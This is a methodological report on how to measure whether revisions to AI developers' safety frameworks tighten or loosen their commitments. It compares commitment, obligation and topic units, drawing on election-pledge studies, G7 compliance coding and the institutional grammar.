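In a four-sentence passage in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train any model as capable as the one that had required the ASL-3 Security Standard until that standard was in place. It said it would monitor each model's abilities during training, pause if necessary and prepare its staff for such pauses. Zhu counts this passage as one commitment, and does the same for a nine-word sentence in that version, "In the security context, we will delete model weights." Version 3.0 loosened the promise about training and removed the one about deletion, which counts as two loosenings. Counting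 sentences would give the training promise four times the weight of the deletion promise only because Anthropic explained it at greater length.

Using commitments as the unit also avoids counting a repeated promise twice. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework contained the instruction "Do not release" for models at the high risk threshold and a full sentence promising not to release such models externally. Zhu combines the two statements into one commitment.

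A list of commitments remains useful after the counting is done. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework, and anyone who checks this has to compare the company's conduct with particular commitments. A researcher who has traced each commitment through the versions can say which ones are still in force.

The drawback of using commitments as the unit is that someone has to decide what counts as a commitment and where each one ends. Political scientists have written rules for both decisions to study whether parties keep their election pledges and whether governments keep their summit commitments.

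### Promises that can be tested

Researchers who study election pledges list the promises in a party's manifesto and check after the election whether the party kept them. *Testing the Mandate Model in Britain and the United States* (Royed 1996) did this for the Reagan and Thatcher years and found that the British Conservatives fulfilled more of their pledges than either American party. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues 2016) extended the method to 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns in 12 countries. *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin and Royed) covers a similar range of countries and concludes that governments usually act on most of their pledges.

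For Thomson and colleagues, a pledge commits a party to "one specific action or outcome", and researchers must be able to determine clearly whether it happened. The strength of the wording doesn't matter, so "we support" can introduce a pledge if the party unequivocally backs a testable action. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" is not a pledge, despite the firm verb, because nobody could establish whether the party had done it.

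To compare the pledges of different parties, they also call two pledges similar if keeping one would at least partly keep the other. A promise to cut a tax rate from 20 to 15 percent is similar to a promise to cut it to 17.5 percent. The same reasoning can help a coder judge whether a revision tightens or loosens a commitment. A company that tests its models every three months also keeps a promise to test them every six months, but testing every six months would break a promise to test every three, so a change from three months to six loosens the commitment.

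Counting only testable promises can bias a study of revisions, however. Suppose a developer replaces "An outside team will test every model" with "We will ensure appropriate testing." Only the old promise is testable, so the coder records a deletion, which counts as a loosening. If another developer makes the reverse edit, the coder records an addition, because the old promise wasn't testable and so wasn't on the coder's list. The loosening share excludes additions, so these two opposite edits give a share of 100 percent instead of 50.

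The condition also leaves out statements that many readers would take as promises. Müller (2019), in *Accountability and the Democratic Mandate*, gave paid online workers 138 sentences from a Canadian Conservative manifesto that nine pledge researchers had already coded. The workers were given the researchers' definition and found almost twice as many pledges. For instance, the party said it would "take steps to help celebrate Canadian history and identity". About 95 percent of the workers called this a pledge, but only one of the nine researchers did. The workers aren't a representative sample of voters, as Müller points out, so the result shows only that people outside the field apply the definition more generously.

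Specialists disagree about testability too. The nine researchers were divided on 50 of the 138 sentences. *Narrow but underdetermined* (Nieminen and Ylisalo, 2025) reports that when two coders classified 486 statements from Finnish manifestos, at least one of them saw a clearly testable pledge in 59, but both did in only 26. One party had promised to create a "credible road map" for raising development aid. One coder thought it was enough to check whether the government had produced a road map, while the other thought someone would also have to judge whether it was credible. Safety frameworks raise the same problem. Meta's version 2 makes the release of some models depend on "sufficient mitigations", and a coder who insists on testability has to decide whether "sufficient" makes the whole promise untestable.

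### When a list is one commitment

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has reported every year since 1996 on whether governments keep the promises they make at G7 summits. Sister groups do the same for the G20 and BRICS. Their shared manual, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), requires a commitment to be discrete, precise, politically binding and directed at the future, and to bind the members themselves.

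Most of the advice on discreteness concerns lists. The manual distinguishes outcomes, which are goals, from instruments, which are the actions that serve them. For example, a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and the development of alternative sources has one outcome and two instruments. The Global Governance Program first defines a commitment by its outcome and says that a series of measures toward one outcome usually isn't a series of commitments, which would make the energy pledge a single commitment. On the next page, however, it counts the same pledge as two because each instrument can be measured separately. The stated reason is that compound statements are hard to score. A government might conserve energy but do nothing about alternative sources, and a single score would have to cover both.

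The more specific rules are easier to apply:

- "And" generally divides a sentence into two commitments, unless the two parts are very similar in substance.
- "Or" doesn't divide it, because a government could keep the promise by doing either thing.
- "Including", followed by a list, doesn't automatically divide it. A 2016 promise to tackle all sources of terrorist financing named seven of them, from extortion to kidnapping for ransom, and counts as one commitment.
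- Coders may divide a statement only once. If it names two instruments and two outcomes, they record two commitments, each with both outcomes, and not four.
- Consecutive sentences can form one commitment if they are closely linked.

These rules settle some of the cases that are hard to code with the other units. The invented promise of outside testing at the start of this report is one commitment, because the four risks it names are all targets of the same tests, just as the seven sources of money are all targets of the same campaign. The promise to restrict access to weights, code and notes and to report any theft is two commitments. The rules don't settle "We will test each model before release and again after every major update." A coder could divide it at "and" or decide that the two rounds of testing are too similar to separate.

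The reason for dividing the energy pledge doesn't apply well to revisions. Someone who studies compliance can split a promise wherever a government could keep one part and break the other. The equivalent test for revisions would split a promise wherever the developer could change one part and leave the rest alone. But a developer can separately change almost any word of a promise, including those that give the deadline, list the risks or name the responsible team, so this test would produce pieces too small to be promises.

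### Tracing commitments through safety frameworks

Zhu applied the commitment unit to safety frameworks on a larger scale than anyone else discussed here. The corpus contains nine companion documents and 43 framework versions, including files that developers replaced without a new version number. It yields 19 pairs of consecutive labeled versions, of which Zhu traced 12. Five of the others are revisions for which Anthropic published a redline. The study mainly aimed to measure how much change developers leave unannounced, and a redline shows every edit. In the eight traced pairs for which the developer published some account of the revision, 64 percent of material changes were missing from that account or only vaguely indicated in it, and 30 percent were missing entirely.

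A statement qualifies as a commitment if its grammatical subject is the developer or a named role within the company and it has a verb such as "will", "must", "intend", "aim", "may" or "consider". Statements of present practice ("we monitor") and conditional promises ("if X, we will Y") also qualify. Zhu excludes descriptions of risks, definitions, other parties' obligations and reports of past tests. This definition is much broader than that of an election pledge because it includes vague promises.

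The grammatical test is simple but doesn't quite match the coding. One of Zhu's calibration examples is a promise that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated through red-teaming". The subject is the safety case, not the developer, yet Zhu codes the change to this promise as a loosening. That seems right, because only the developer could keep the promise. Read strictly, the test would also exclude "An outside team will test the model", even though the developer has to arrange the testing. The Global Governance Program handles such cases better by considering who controls the actor. "NATO should" can introduce a G7 commitment, because G7 members have predominant influence in NATO, but it can't introduce a BRICS commitment.

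"May" causes a different problem, because it can either weaken a promise or give the company permission. In version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, two executives "may approve" interim measures if the required safeguards can't be ready in time. This sentence has the right kind of subject and verb, but it gives the company more freedom. Zhu sensibly treats it as part of the successor to an older promise to pause, and codes that promise as loosened. A coder who listed the sentence separately would record a new commitment.

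To match two versions, the coder starts from the earlier one and looks for each commitment's counterpart, the later passage that deals with the same kind of matter and the same object. The coder then adds the commitments that have no predecessor. Each commitment receives one of six outcomes:

- Retained: nothing material changed.
- Strengthened: the commitment became stricter.
- Weakened: it became less strict, or it changed in both directions.
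- Removed: it has no counterpart.
- Relocated: it survives only in a companion document or among nonbinding recommendations.
- Added: it appears only in the later version.

The twelve pairs produced 710 coded commitments, including the additions.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments individually. A spot check of 45 others led to one changed code, and Zhu accepted the rest. Three repeat runs by the same model disagreed with some of the resulting codes, so Zhu re-examined all 249 commitments affected. No human coded independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the results. The repeat runs used the existing list of commitments, so they couldn't test whether another reader would have drawn up the same list.

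### What makes a change material

Zhu treats a change as material if it alters at least one of six dimensions of a commitment. The disclosure example in this table is invented, and the others come from the corpus.

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Meta stopped including models that only match the most capable existing ones, and kept those that exceed them |
| Threshold or trigger | xAI replaced a maximum dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK with general criteria for acceptable risk |
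| Actor | xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards |
| Strength of obligation | OpenAI's promise to continue enabling outside research and government access became a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation |
| Scope of disclosure | A developer promises to publish a summary of its test results instead of the full results |
| Consequence | Meta's response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

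Zhu ranks verbs in four groups by the strength of the obligation they express. The strongest group is "must", "will", "commit to" and statements of present practice, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". A change from "will" to "aim to" is material, but a change from "must" to "will" is not. Present practice is in the strongest group because policy documents normally use the present tense for standing commitments. That is a reasonable reading of "We monitor all high-risk use", though a company could argue that it was only describing its practice at the time.

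Dropping an item from a list is material if "including" introduces the list, because the developer had guaranteed to cover everything it named, but not if "such as" or "for example" introduces it, provided the underlying rule stays the same. Zhu relates this distinction to conventions for interpreting legal texts. It makes coding more consistent, but gives a lot of weight to wording that the developer's staff may have chosen casually.

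Zhu rejected counting textual edits, which would have included editorial changes, and two other ways to identify changes. One was to score each version against an outside rubric, such as a published list of 65 criteria for framework quality. This would have measured how good the framework was, not how a particular commitment had changed, and would have missed changes to any commitment the rubric doesn't cover.

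The other option was to code only the strength of the verbs. A coder could do this almost mechanically, but Zhu found that changes of scope, actor and consequence make up most of the material changes in the corpus. Microsoft, for instance, kept the verb "will" but changed how often it promises to discuss possible improvements to its framework, from every six months to at least every twelve months.

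### Which way the commitments moved

Of the 306 material changes that Zhu traced from an earlier version, 230 loosened, removed or relocated a commitment. The loosening share is 75 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 70 to 80 percent). Loosenings are the majority in nine of the twelve pairs.

| Revision | Commitments in earlier version | Changed materially | Loosened, removed or relocated | Loosening share |
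|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 57 | 47 | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 60 | 56 | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 41 | 32 | 30 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 23 | 17 | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 24 | 11 | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 40 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 15 | 11 | 73% |
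| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 27 | 17 | 63% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 34 | 24 | 71% |
| All twelve | 536 | 306 | 230 | 75% |

The column for the earlier versions shows how many existing commitments changed, which the loosening share does not. Across the twelve pairs, 43 percent of existing commitments became looser or left the framework, and about as many did not change materially. The revisions also differ greatly in size. Anthropic replaced or altered most of its policy in version 3.0, while xAI changed only one commitment in ten days in February 2025. That one change puts the xAI pair among the nine in which most changes were loosenings.

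Most loosened commitments remain in the framework in some form. In the eight pairs with a published account of the revision, Zhu coded 148 commitments as weakened, 31 as removed and eight as relocated. A researcher who looked only for removed commitments would have missed most of the loosening.

Counting a relocated promise as a loosening is debatable, since the companion document may bind the company just as firmly. For example, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into the document it uses to comply with SB 53. But there are so few relocations that the share stays at 75 percent without them. Leaving out changes in both directions lowers it to 70 percent.

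The overall result doesn't depend on any single company either. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 loosenings, and without them the share is 67 percent. Leaving out any other developer gives a share between 73 and 78 percent.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow, though. It treats the 306 changes as independent, but they come from only twelve revisions, and a company that decides to make its policy more flexible will loosen many commitments at once. The sample also leaves out most of Anthropic's small revisions, such as version 3.2, which tightened a commitment. The 75 percent figure therefore describes only the revisions that Zhu traced.

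The newsletter article on Google DeepMind's version 3.1 judged it an improvement overall, and Zhu found more tightenings (ten) than loosenings (six). OpenAI said its version 2 brought stronger requirements, but Zhu found only two tightenings and 30 loosenings among the existing commitments. OpenAI may have been referring to new commitments, which the loosening share excludes.

### Where one commitment ends

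Zhu explains how to recognize a commitment but not where it ends. The rules refer to the subject and verb of a sentence, but some of the resulting units contain several sentences. In the four-sentence passage about training, Anthropic uses "we will" in three sentences: it will not train certain models, will pause, and will set expectations with its staff. Each of those sentences meets the test by itself. A coder could reasonably record three commitments, or could agree with Zhu that the pause and the preparation of staff only explain how Anthropic will keep the main promise.

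In that case a different boundary would change only the number of loosenings, but in others it can also change whether a revision is coded as a loosening or a tightening. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would carry out a full assessment of a model if the model had become notably better on tests, which the company defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources behind a model), or if six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time. Zhu treats all of this as one commitment, matches it to version 3.0's promise to publish risk reports every three to six months, and counts the change as one loosening.

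If the coder instead treats each circumstance as a separate commitment, the compute trigger and the officer's power have no counterpart in the revised policy, so the coder records two loosenings. The six-month trigger does have a counterpart, with an interval of six months or less. If a risk report is an adequate substitute for a full assessment, the coder would have to record no material change for that trigger, or even a tightening. Zhu's single code is defensible, but it depends on where the boundaries between commitments are drawn, which the rules don't specify.

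The first version of the coding recorded a removal here because the model had found no counterpart for the triggers. Zhu changed the code to a weakening after two of the repeat runs matched the triggers with the risk reports. Both codes are loosenings, so the loosening share stayed the same. The match still affects the total number of changes, since a coder who rejects it would have to record the risk reports as a separate addition.

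Zhu sometimes settled such questions case by case. In xAI's August 2025 revision, a sentence about what the company "may also provide" could be read as what was left of an earlier promise of outside testing. Zhu decided that it was a separate commitment about disclosure and that the promise of testing remained in another sentence. Recording such decisions makes the coding easier to check, but it doesn't settle how to code other ambiguous passages.

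The Global Governance Program's rules for lists could fill part of the gap. Its rule about "and" would give a coder a reason to separate the promise not to train from the promise to prepare staff, and to keep a list of tested risks together. The exception for parts with similar substance would still require judgment, so researchers would do best to publish a list of decided cases along with the rule.

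### Definitions and thresholds

Of Zhu's rules, the exclusion of definitions is the hardest to reconcile with the coding. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that accelerate AI research. A model crossed it if it had sped up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, or if it "can" do so. In version 3.0 the model must already have been used in this way, and the comparison is with "historical rates". Zhu codes this change as a loosened commitment. But the passage defines a threshold, and the developer isn't its subject, so on a literal reading it isn't a commitment.

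The reason recorded for the code is the loss of a numerical anchor. That reason is also awkward, because the figure was given as an example, after "e.g.", and Zhu doesn't regard changes to illustrative examples as material unless they alter the rule. The stronger reasons for calling this a loosening are that Google DeepMind replaced a dated baseline with a vague one and stopped counting models that could accelerate research but hadn't yet done so.

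Applying the exclusion strictly would make the results worse, because a developer can postpone its duties by raising a threshold. Zhu evidently recognizes this, since one commitment category covers what result counts as crossing a threshold. That category also covers the timing of tests and contains 69 material changes.

Researchers could handle definitions consistently in either of two ways. They could treat a definition as a unit whenever a commitment depends on it, and count a change to it once. Or they could leave definitions off the list and record the change under every commitment that uses the defined term. Anthropic's new definition of a "highly capable" model in version 3.1 is one change under the first rule and three under the second, even though researchers using either rule are counting commitments.

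## Obligations as the unit

The best argument for counting obligations, with each rule as one unit, is that a safety framework matters mainly for what it requires of the developer. Coders may disagree about where a commitment ends, since it can run to several sentences, but with obligations, a second action or trigger means a second rule. The coder can also name the part of a rule that a revision changed. "The company will still test its models, but only after a later trigger" gives a critic a more specific claim to dispute than "the testing commitment became weaker."

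Policy researchers have divided laws into rules of this kind since 2010, using a method known as the institutional grammar.

### The parts of a rule

In *A Grammar of Institutions*, Crawford and Ostrom (1995) sorted the shared expectations that govern behavior into rules, norms and shared strategies. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz explain in *The Institutional Grammar* that Crawford and Ostrom were looking for general "building blocks" that would distinguish these types. The original grammar had five parts, and other researchers added the object in 2011.

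| Part | Name in the grammar | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Attribute | Who carries out the action |
| Modal force | Deontic | Whether the actor must, should, may or must not act |
| Action | Aim | What the actor does or refrains from doing |
| Object | Object | Who or what receives the action |
| Conditions | Condition | When, where and how the statement applies |
| Consequence | Or else | What happens if the actor doesn't comply |

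*The Use of the Institutional Grammar 1.0 for Institutional Analysis* (Pieper, Virgüez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates strategies, norms and rules with examples from traffic. "Long-distance travelers drive in the left lane" is a strategy, because it has an actor, an action and a condition but no modal. "Drivers may use the left lane if they have a passenger" is a norm. It becomes a rule if drivers without a passenger have to pay a fine.

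By this test most promises in safety frameworks are norms, since a developer that promises to test its models usually states no penalty for failing to do so. But Pieper and colleagues also call a statement a rule if a penalty laid down elsewhere applies to it. A law that punished companies for breaching their own frameworks could turn every norm in a framework into a rule without changing its text. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) goes further and argues that, apart from routine behavior, some "or else" can always be assumed. The simplest way to count revisions is to include promises with and without penalties, and to treat a newly stated penalty as a change to one part of the promise.

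The original types also conflict with Zhu's coding. "We monitor all high-risk use" has no modal verb, so Crawford and Ostrom would class it as a strategy, which has less force than a norm. Zhu puts such present-tense statements in the strongest group. If a developer changed the sentence to "We will monitor all high-risk use", a coder who followed the grammar literally would record a tightening, while Zhu would record no material change. Zhu's reading suits company policies better, but both coders would include the sentence in the list.

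### Splitting compound rules

Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues (2010) were the first to code legislation with the grammar, applying it to two American laws in *A systematic approach to institutional analysis*. They presented it as a reliable way to collect data that also conveys what the laws mean. Early coders usually looked for a sentence's subject, verb, objects and prepositional phrases. According to Pieper and colleagues, adding the object as a separate part made the coding more valid and more reliable.

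A sentence can still contain several rules. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) revised the grammar and introduced the atomic statement, in which each part has only one value. "Organic farmers must commit to organic farming standards" is atomic. If the sentence also requires the farmers to accommodate regular reviews, it has two actions, and the coder splits it into two atomic statements joined by "and". The coder also splits statements joined by "or", but records them as alternatives.

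The revised grammar also lets coders fill in parts that the drafter left out. When a regulation says that notifications "must be sent to farmers" within 30 days, the coder rewrites the sentence with the certifier as the actor. The same step solves the problem with Zhu's test of the grammatical subject, because the coder can rewrite "The safety case will be updated" as "The company will update the safety case". If a rule states no condition, the coder records that it applies under all conditions.

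Splitting settles some of the cases that the commitment unit leaves open. In Anthropic's version 2.2, Zhu counted the passage on when to carry out a full assessment as one commitment. The atomic rule splits it into three statements: two duties with different triggers, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's power to order an assessment.

But the number of atomic statements can grow quickly, because each alternative in one part of a statement combines with each alternative in the others. In *IG Parser*, Frantz (2025) gives the example of an officer who observes or is made aware of a violation and must fine and report the violator. Two ways of learning about the violation and two required actions make four atomic statements. The Global Governance Program avoids this by allowing coders of summit commitments to divide a statement only once.

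In the invented passage about outside testing at the start of this report, someone who counts duties in the ordinary sense finds one, the duty to have an outside team test the model. A coder who splits the list of risks finds four atomic duties, plus a definition of "outside team". Frantz and Siddiki accept that a livestock producer's duty to "establish and maintain" suitable living conditions can stay in one statement, because both verbs share all the other parts, but they recommend two statements because that makes later coding easier. A revision study needs a fixed rule. The rule closest to what most readers mean by an obligation would be to split different actions and different triggers but keep a list of objects together.

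### One commitment, part by part

Version 2 of Meta's framework bans external deployment of a model if testing before mitigation suggests that the model has crossed the high risk threshold. It makes an exception if Meta has strong additional evidence that its mitigations will withstand attacks and bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

A coder parsing the ban has to separate two types of condition. Frantz and Siddiki distinguish activation conditions, which determine when a rule applies, from execution constraints, which limit how the actor carries out the action. In their example, "At 8am, farmers may begin selling their goods in accordance with market rules", the time is the activation condition and the market rules are the execution constraint. In Meta's ban, the test result is an activation condition, or trigger, and "externally" is an execution constraint. The exception is also an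 activation condition, in negative form, because the ban applies only if the exception does not.

The changes in the third column are invented, and each leaves the rest of the ban as it was.

| Part | Meta's version 2 | Invented change | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "we" | Only Meta's product teams | Loosening |
| Modal force | "will not" | "aim not to" | Loosening |
| Action | "deploy" | Deploy or share | Tightening |
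| Object | "the model" | The model and any smaller model trained from it | Tightening |
| Trigger | Testing "suggests" high risk | Testing "proves" high risk | Loosening |
| Exception | "strong additional evidence" | "evidence" | Loosening |
| Constraint | "externally" | Word deleted | Tightening |
| Consequence for breach | None stated | Meta will withdraw the model | Tightening |

The last change is a tightening because it adds a duty that applies once Meta has broken the ban. The other seven codes follow the reasoning that election researchers apply to similar pledges. A change tightens the ban if Meta could comply with the old wording while breaking the new one, and loosens it if the reverse is true. For example, if Meta deployed a dangerous model only among its own staff, it would comply with the present ban but break a ban without the word "externally".

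That deletion tightens the rule only because the rule is a prohibition. Suppose a company promises to report any theft of a model and later adds "within 24 hours". The added constraint tightens the promise, because fewer ways of reporting now satisfy it. If the company instead adds "if the thief took a complete model", the new trigger loosens it. For the three basic types of rule, the usual directions are:

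| Type of rule | Adding a trigger | Adding a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Duty ("we will") | Loosens | Tightens |
| Prohibition ("we will not") | Loosens | Loosens |
| Permission ("we may") | Tightens | Tightens |

A coder who treats every added condition as extra strictness will make mistakes. For example, adding "where possible" to a duty loosens it. Frantz and Siddiki list the phrase among those that usually signal an activation condition, which limits when the duty applies.

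The same procedure helps with the change Meta actually made. Version 1.1 contained the ban without the exception. Zhu coded the commitment as weakened and flagged it as moving in both directions, but the published note covers only the loosening. Parsing both versions shows where the commitment might have tightened. The old ban applied if the results of Meta's evaluations "indicate" high risk, and the new one applies if testing done before any mitigation "suggests" it, which is arguably easier to meet. The added exception still matters far more, because it allows Meta to release models that version 1.1 would have barred.

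### Parts and dimensions

Zhu's six dimensions of material change overlap with the parts of a rule. Actor and strength of obligation correspond directly to the grammar's actor and modal, and "threshold or trigger" covers activation conditions. Scope and disclosure usually concern the object or a constraint. "Consequence" is misleading because Zhu uses it for what the developer does when a model reaches a certain result, which makes Meta's whole ban a consequence of the test. In the grammar, the ban is the action, and the consequence is what happens if Meta breaks it.

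Zhu used the dimensions to decide whether a commitment had changed materially, and a study of obligations could use the parts in the same way. A researcher might instead make each changed part the unit. When "We will test every model twice a year" becomes "We will test our largest models four times a year", the object becomes narrower and the constraint stricter. Counting parts would give one loosening and one tightening, so the coder wouldn't need a code for mixed changes.

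Deletions make it impractical to count changes to each part of a rule. If a company drops a rule, it removes an actor, a modal, an action, an object and a constraint. Counting this as five loosenings would be absurd, but counting it as one would give a deleted rule the same weight as a single altered word. It seems better to count rules and use the parts to describe how each one changed.

Studies that count parts have run into related difficulties. Pieper and colleagues reviewed 51 articles that applied or refined the original grammar and found that 27 used frequencies, such as how many rules and norms a policy contained or how often each modal appeared. One study they describe compared university tobacco policies by their proportions of rules, norms and strategies, and concluded that policies without enforceable penalties would fail to secure compliance. Earlier reviewers had criticized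 such counts as a limited way to analyze how a policy works. Pieper and colleagues add that coding every statement produces a lot of data, which researchers have struggled to combine into conclusions about whole policies, and that the original grammar doesn't record the links between statements.

### Comparing two versions of a law

The grammar comes from the study of laws and shared resources, but researchers have also applied it to policy change. Weible and Carter (2015), in *The composition of policy change*, drew on it to compare the text of Colorado's smoking bans of 1977 and 2006.

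In *Comparing and Analyzing Policy Formulation of Proposed and Final Public Policies*, Chen, Weible and colleagues (2023) compared the introduced and passed versions of 105 oil and gas bills from six American states. They considered a sentence-by-sentence comparison infeasible because the text changed so much between versions. Instead, they treated each bill as one unit and used a dictionary of terms to extract the grammar's parts from it. On average across the states, bills expanded more than they shrank on these measures, though not in every state.

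Chen and colleagues found that their indicators could reliably track change across many bills but did not necessarily capture the substance of change in any one of them. This limitation also matters for safety frameworks, because a study of them covers few documents and its readers want to know exactly what changed in each. With a dozen version pairs, coders can match rules by meaning, as Zhu matched commitments, and don't need to rely on a dictionary.

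The main obstacle is the labor of hand coding, which Pieper and colleagues say has limited the use of the grammar. They describe two attempts to automate it, one of which still required a lot of manual preparation. After a coder marks the parts of each sentence with symbols, Frantz's IG Parser checks that the notation is complete, splits compound statements into atomic ones and exports the result as a table or a diagram. Coders can also attach labels, for example to mark "must" as highly stringent, which would let them record a ranking of modals along with the rules.

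IG Parser also accepts markup from other software, so a language model could draft the markup for a whole framework. The program would detect a missing bracket, but not a constraint that the model had marked as a trigger. As the table of directions shows, that mistake can reverse the code for a change to a duty, so a person would still have to check the parse of every rule that changed.

### Counting restriction words

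RegData, which scholars at George Mason University's Mercatus Center launched in 2012, measures the amount of regulation without parsing the text. According to the center's *A Snapshot of Regulatory Restrictions in the Great Lakes Region*, a program counts five terms that indicate an obligation to comply: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". A machine-learning algorithm then estimates which industries each regulation affects.

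The method needs few resources and is easy to repeat, so it is suitable for tracking a large body of text over time. The Mercatus Center runs a tracker that counts these terms in the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of American federal agencies, and recommends it to agencies that want to monitor how well they are simplifying their rules. Interest in such tools reflects concern about the cost of accumulated rules. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that regulatory accumulation reduces annual economic growth in the United States by nearly a percentage point, and argues for computational approaches to regulation.

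There are several objections to using the word count as a measure of restriction:

- Each term counts once, whether it introduces a trivial duty or a costly one.
- A single "must" can govern a long list of duties, as it does in the rule about livestock.
- "The company is not required to report" adds one to the count, although it removes a duty.
- "May not" can express doubt, as in "the test may not detect every risk".
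- A change to the conditions of a rule leaves the count the same, however much it narrows the rule.

The count also depends on drafting habits. FinRegRag's *The Rise of “Must” In Bank Regulatory Restrictions* reports that by 2016 "must" had become the most frequent of the five terms in the rules covering three federal bank regulators. Replacing "shall" with "must" doesn't affect the total because both are on the list, but replacing "shall" with "will" would reduce it even if the duty stayed the same. Some of these errors may cancel out across a collection as large as the federal code, but there is much less chance of that in a short framework.

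This problem arises in safety frameworks because developers usually bind themselves with "will". Meta's ban contains none of the five terms in either version, so the program would count zero restrictions both before and after the revision. The result is even worse for Anthropic's first revision. In version 1.0, the company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't comply with the matching safety procedures, but that sentence contains none of the five terms. In the passage that Zhu quotes as its successor, the company promises to "act promptly" to reduce interim risk until the "ASL-3 Required Safeguards" are in place. That name appears twice, so a program that ignores capitalization would count "Required" as two new restrictions in a passage that Zhu codes as a loosening.

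Adding "will" to the list would catch more explicit promises, but it would also bring in predictions about what a model will be able to do. The longer list would still miss commitments in the present tense, such as "We monitor all high-risk use". It would also miss most changes within a rule, such as when Microsoft lengthened the interval between discussions of its framework.

A count of the word "will" could serve as a quick alert, since a sharp drop would be a reason to read the new version closely, but it can't show whether a revision tightened or loosened a framework. Parsing handles explicit duties much better, including those in the present tense, as long as the statement tells someone to do something.

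### Statements that define

Many important passages in a framework define what counts as a dangerous capability. They determine when duties apply but impose none themselves. A researcher who counts only duties would miss Google DeepMind's change to its research threshold, and Zhu's codebook, read literally, would also exclude it.

Frantz and Siddiki propose coding such passages as a separate class. They distinguish regulative statements, which direct or permit someone's behavior, from constitutive statements, which define or modify something in the system that the rules govern. The main parts of a constitutive statement are the entity it defines, the properties it assigns to that entity, and a verb such as "is" or "means" that connects them. Modal force and conditions are optional or may be implied. Frantz and Siddiki advise researchers to code a document's definitions and preamble as well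 as its instructions.

In Anthropic's version 3.1, the entity is a "highly capable" model, and the properties are the two alternative tests for that label. Both tests are new, so the coder would record a change to the properties. The duties that use the term keep their own entries, with their wording unchanged. Frantz and Siddiki note that coding definitions lets a computer link the statements that rely on them, so a program could list the affected duties once a coder had marked the terms.

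Whether a change to a definition tightens or loosens a policy depends on the rules that use the definition. Widening "highly capable" to include more models would tighten the duties that apply to such models, while widening "outside team" to include the company's paid consultants would loosen a duty to use an outside team. If a definition is used in both a duty and an exemption, a single edit may tighten one and loosen the other. Researchers should report changes to definitions separately, with the number of duties each one affects, because the main tally would count a change to a threshold that triggers twenty duties the same as a change to one duty.

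Coders also have to decide whether a statement is constitutive or regulative, which isn't always obvious. Frantz and Siddiki suggest asking what happens if someone violates the statement. It is constitutive if something, such as a valid certificate, fails to come into existence, and regulative if someone has only failed in a duty. They also treat statements that confer a right or authority as constitutive. On that basis, Anthropic's provision that two executives "may approve" interim measures arguably defines their powers, but a coder could equally read it as a permission to act.

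Exemptions are even harder to classify. Frantz and Siddiki imagine a paragraph in a set of rules for organic farms saying that the other paragraphs do not apply to traces of genetically modified material. A coder who reads only the statement as written would classify it as constitutive, because it modifies the system. A coder who also follows its links to the other rules would restate it as an instruction to farms about what they may or may not do, and so classify it as regulative. Frantz and Siddiki recommend choosing one scope of reading before coding starts, or coding such statements both ways.

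A footnote in OpenAI's version 2 contains a similar exemption. Under it, models that the company distills or fine-tunes from a model below the "High" capability threshold will ordinarily not require additional safety measures. Zhu treats the footnote as a loosening. Under the grammar, a coder who read it narrowly would list it as a new constitutive statement and leave it out of the count of loosened duties. A coder who read it widely would treat it as an exception to the duties it limits and record each of those duties as loosened.

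## Sections, topics and checklist criteria as the unit

Researchers who count commitments or obligations have to match each unit in one version with its successor in the next and decide how to treat definitions and exemptions that affect many units. They can avoid most of this work by treating everything a framework contains on one subject, such as outside testing, as a single unit.

Large units are most useful when a developer rewrites the whole document. A researcher who codes by topic can ask how often Anthropic must examine its models' risks under each version, without deciding whether the risk reports in version 3.0 are the successor to the old triggers for a full assessment. The researcher could also compare version 1.0 with version 3.4 without tracing changes through the seven versions in between.

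A topic, like a commitment, counts once no matter how much the developer writes about it. Coding by topic also includes additions in the comparison. Suppose a developer deletes a promise of one outside test a year and elsewhere promises to give outside testers permanent access. If a coder doesn't match the two promises, they record a loosening and an addition, and only the loosening is used to calculate the loosening share. A coder who judges outside testing as a whole can conclude that it became stricter.

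Sections are the easiest large units to find because the developer has already marked them with headings. But the headings can change between versions. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 has a new governance section, although version 3.0 already contained provisions about governance. A researcher who wants to follow several versions or compare developers therefore needs a fixed list of topics.

### One topic per item

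Political scientists have used such lists for decades. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started the Policy Agendas Project in the early 1990s to study which problems have had the American government's attention since the Second World War. Its successor, the Comparative Agendas Project, also applies the method to other countries. The codebook has about twenty major topics, such as health, defense and the environment, and more than 200 subtopics.

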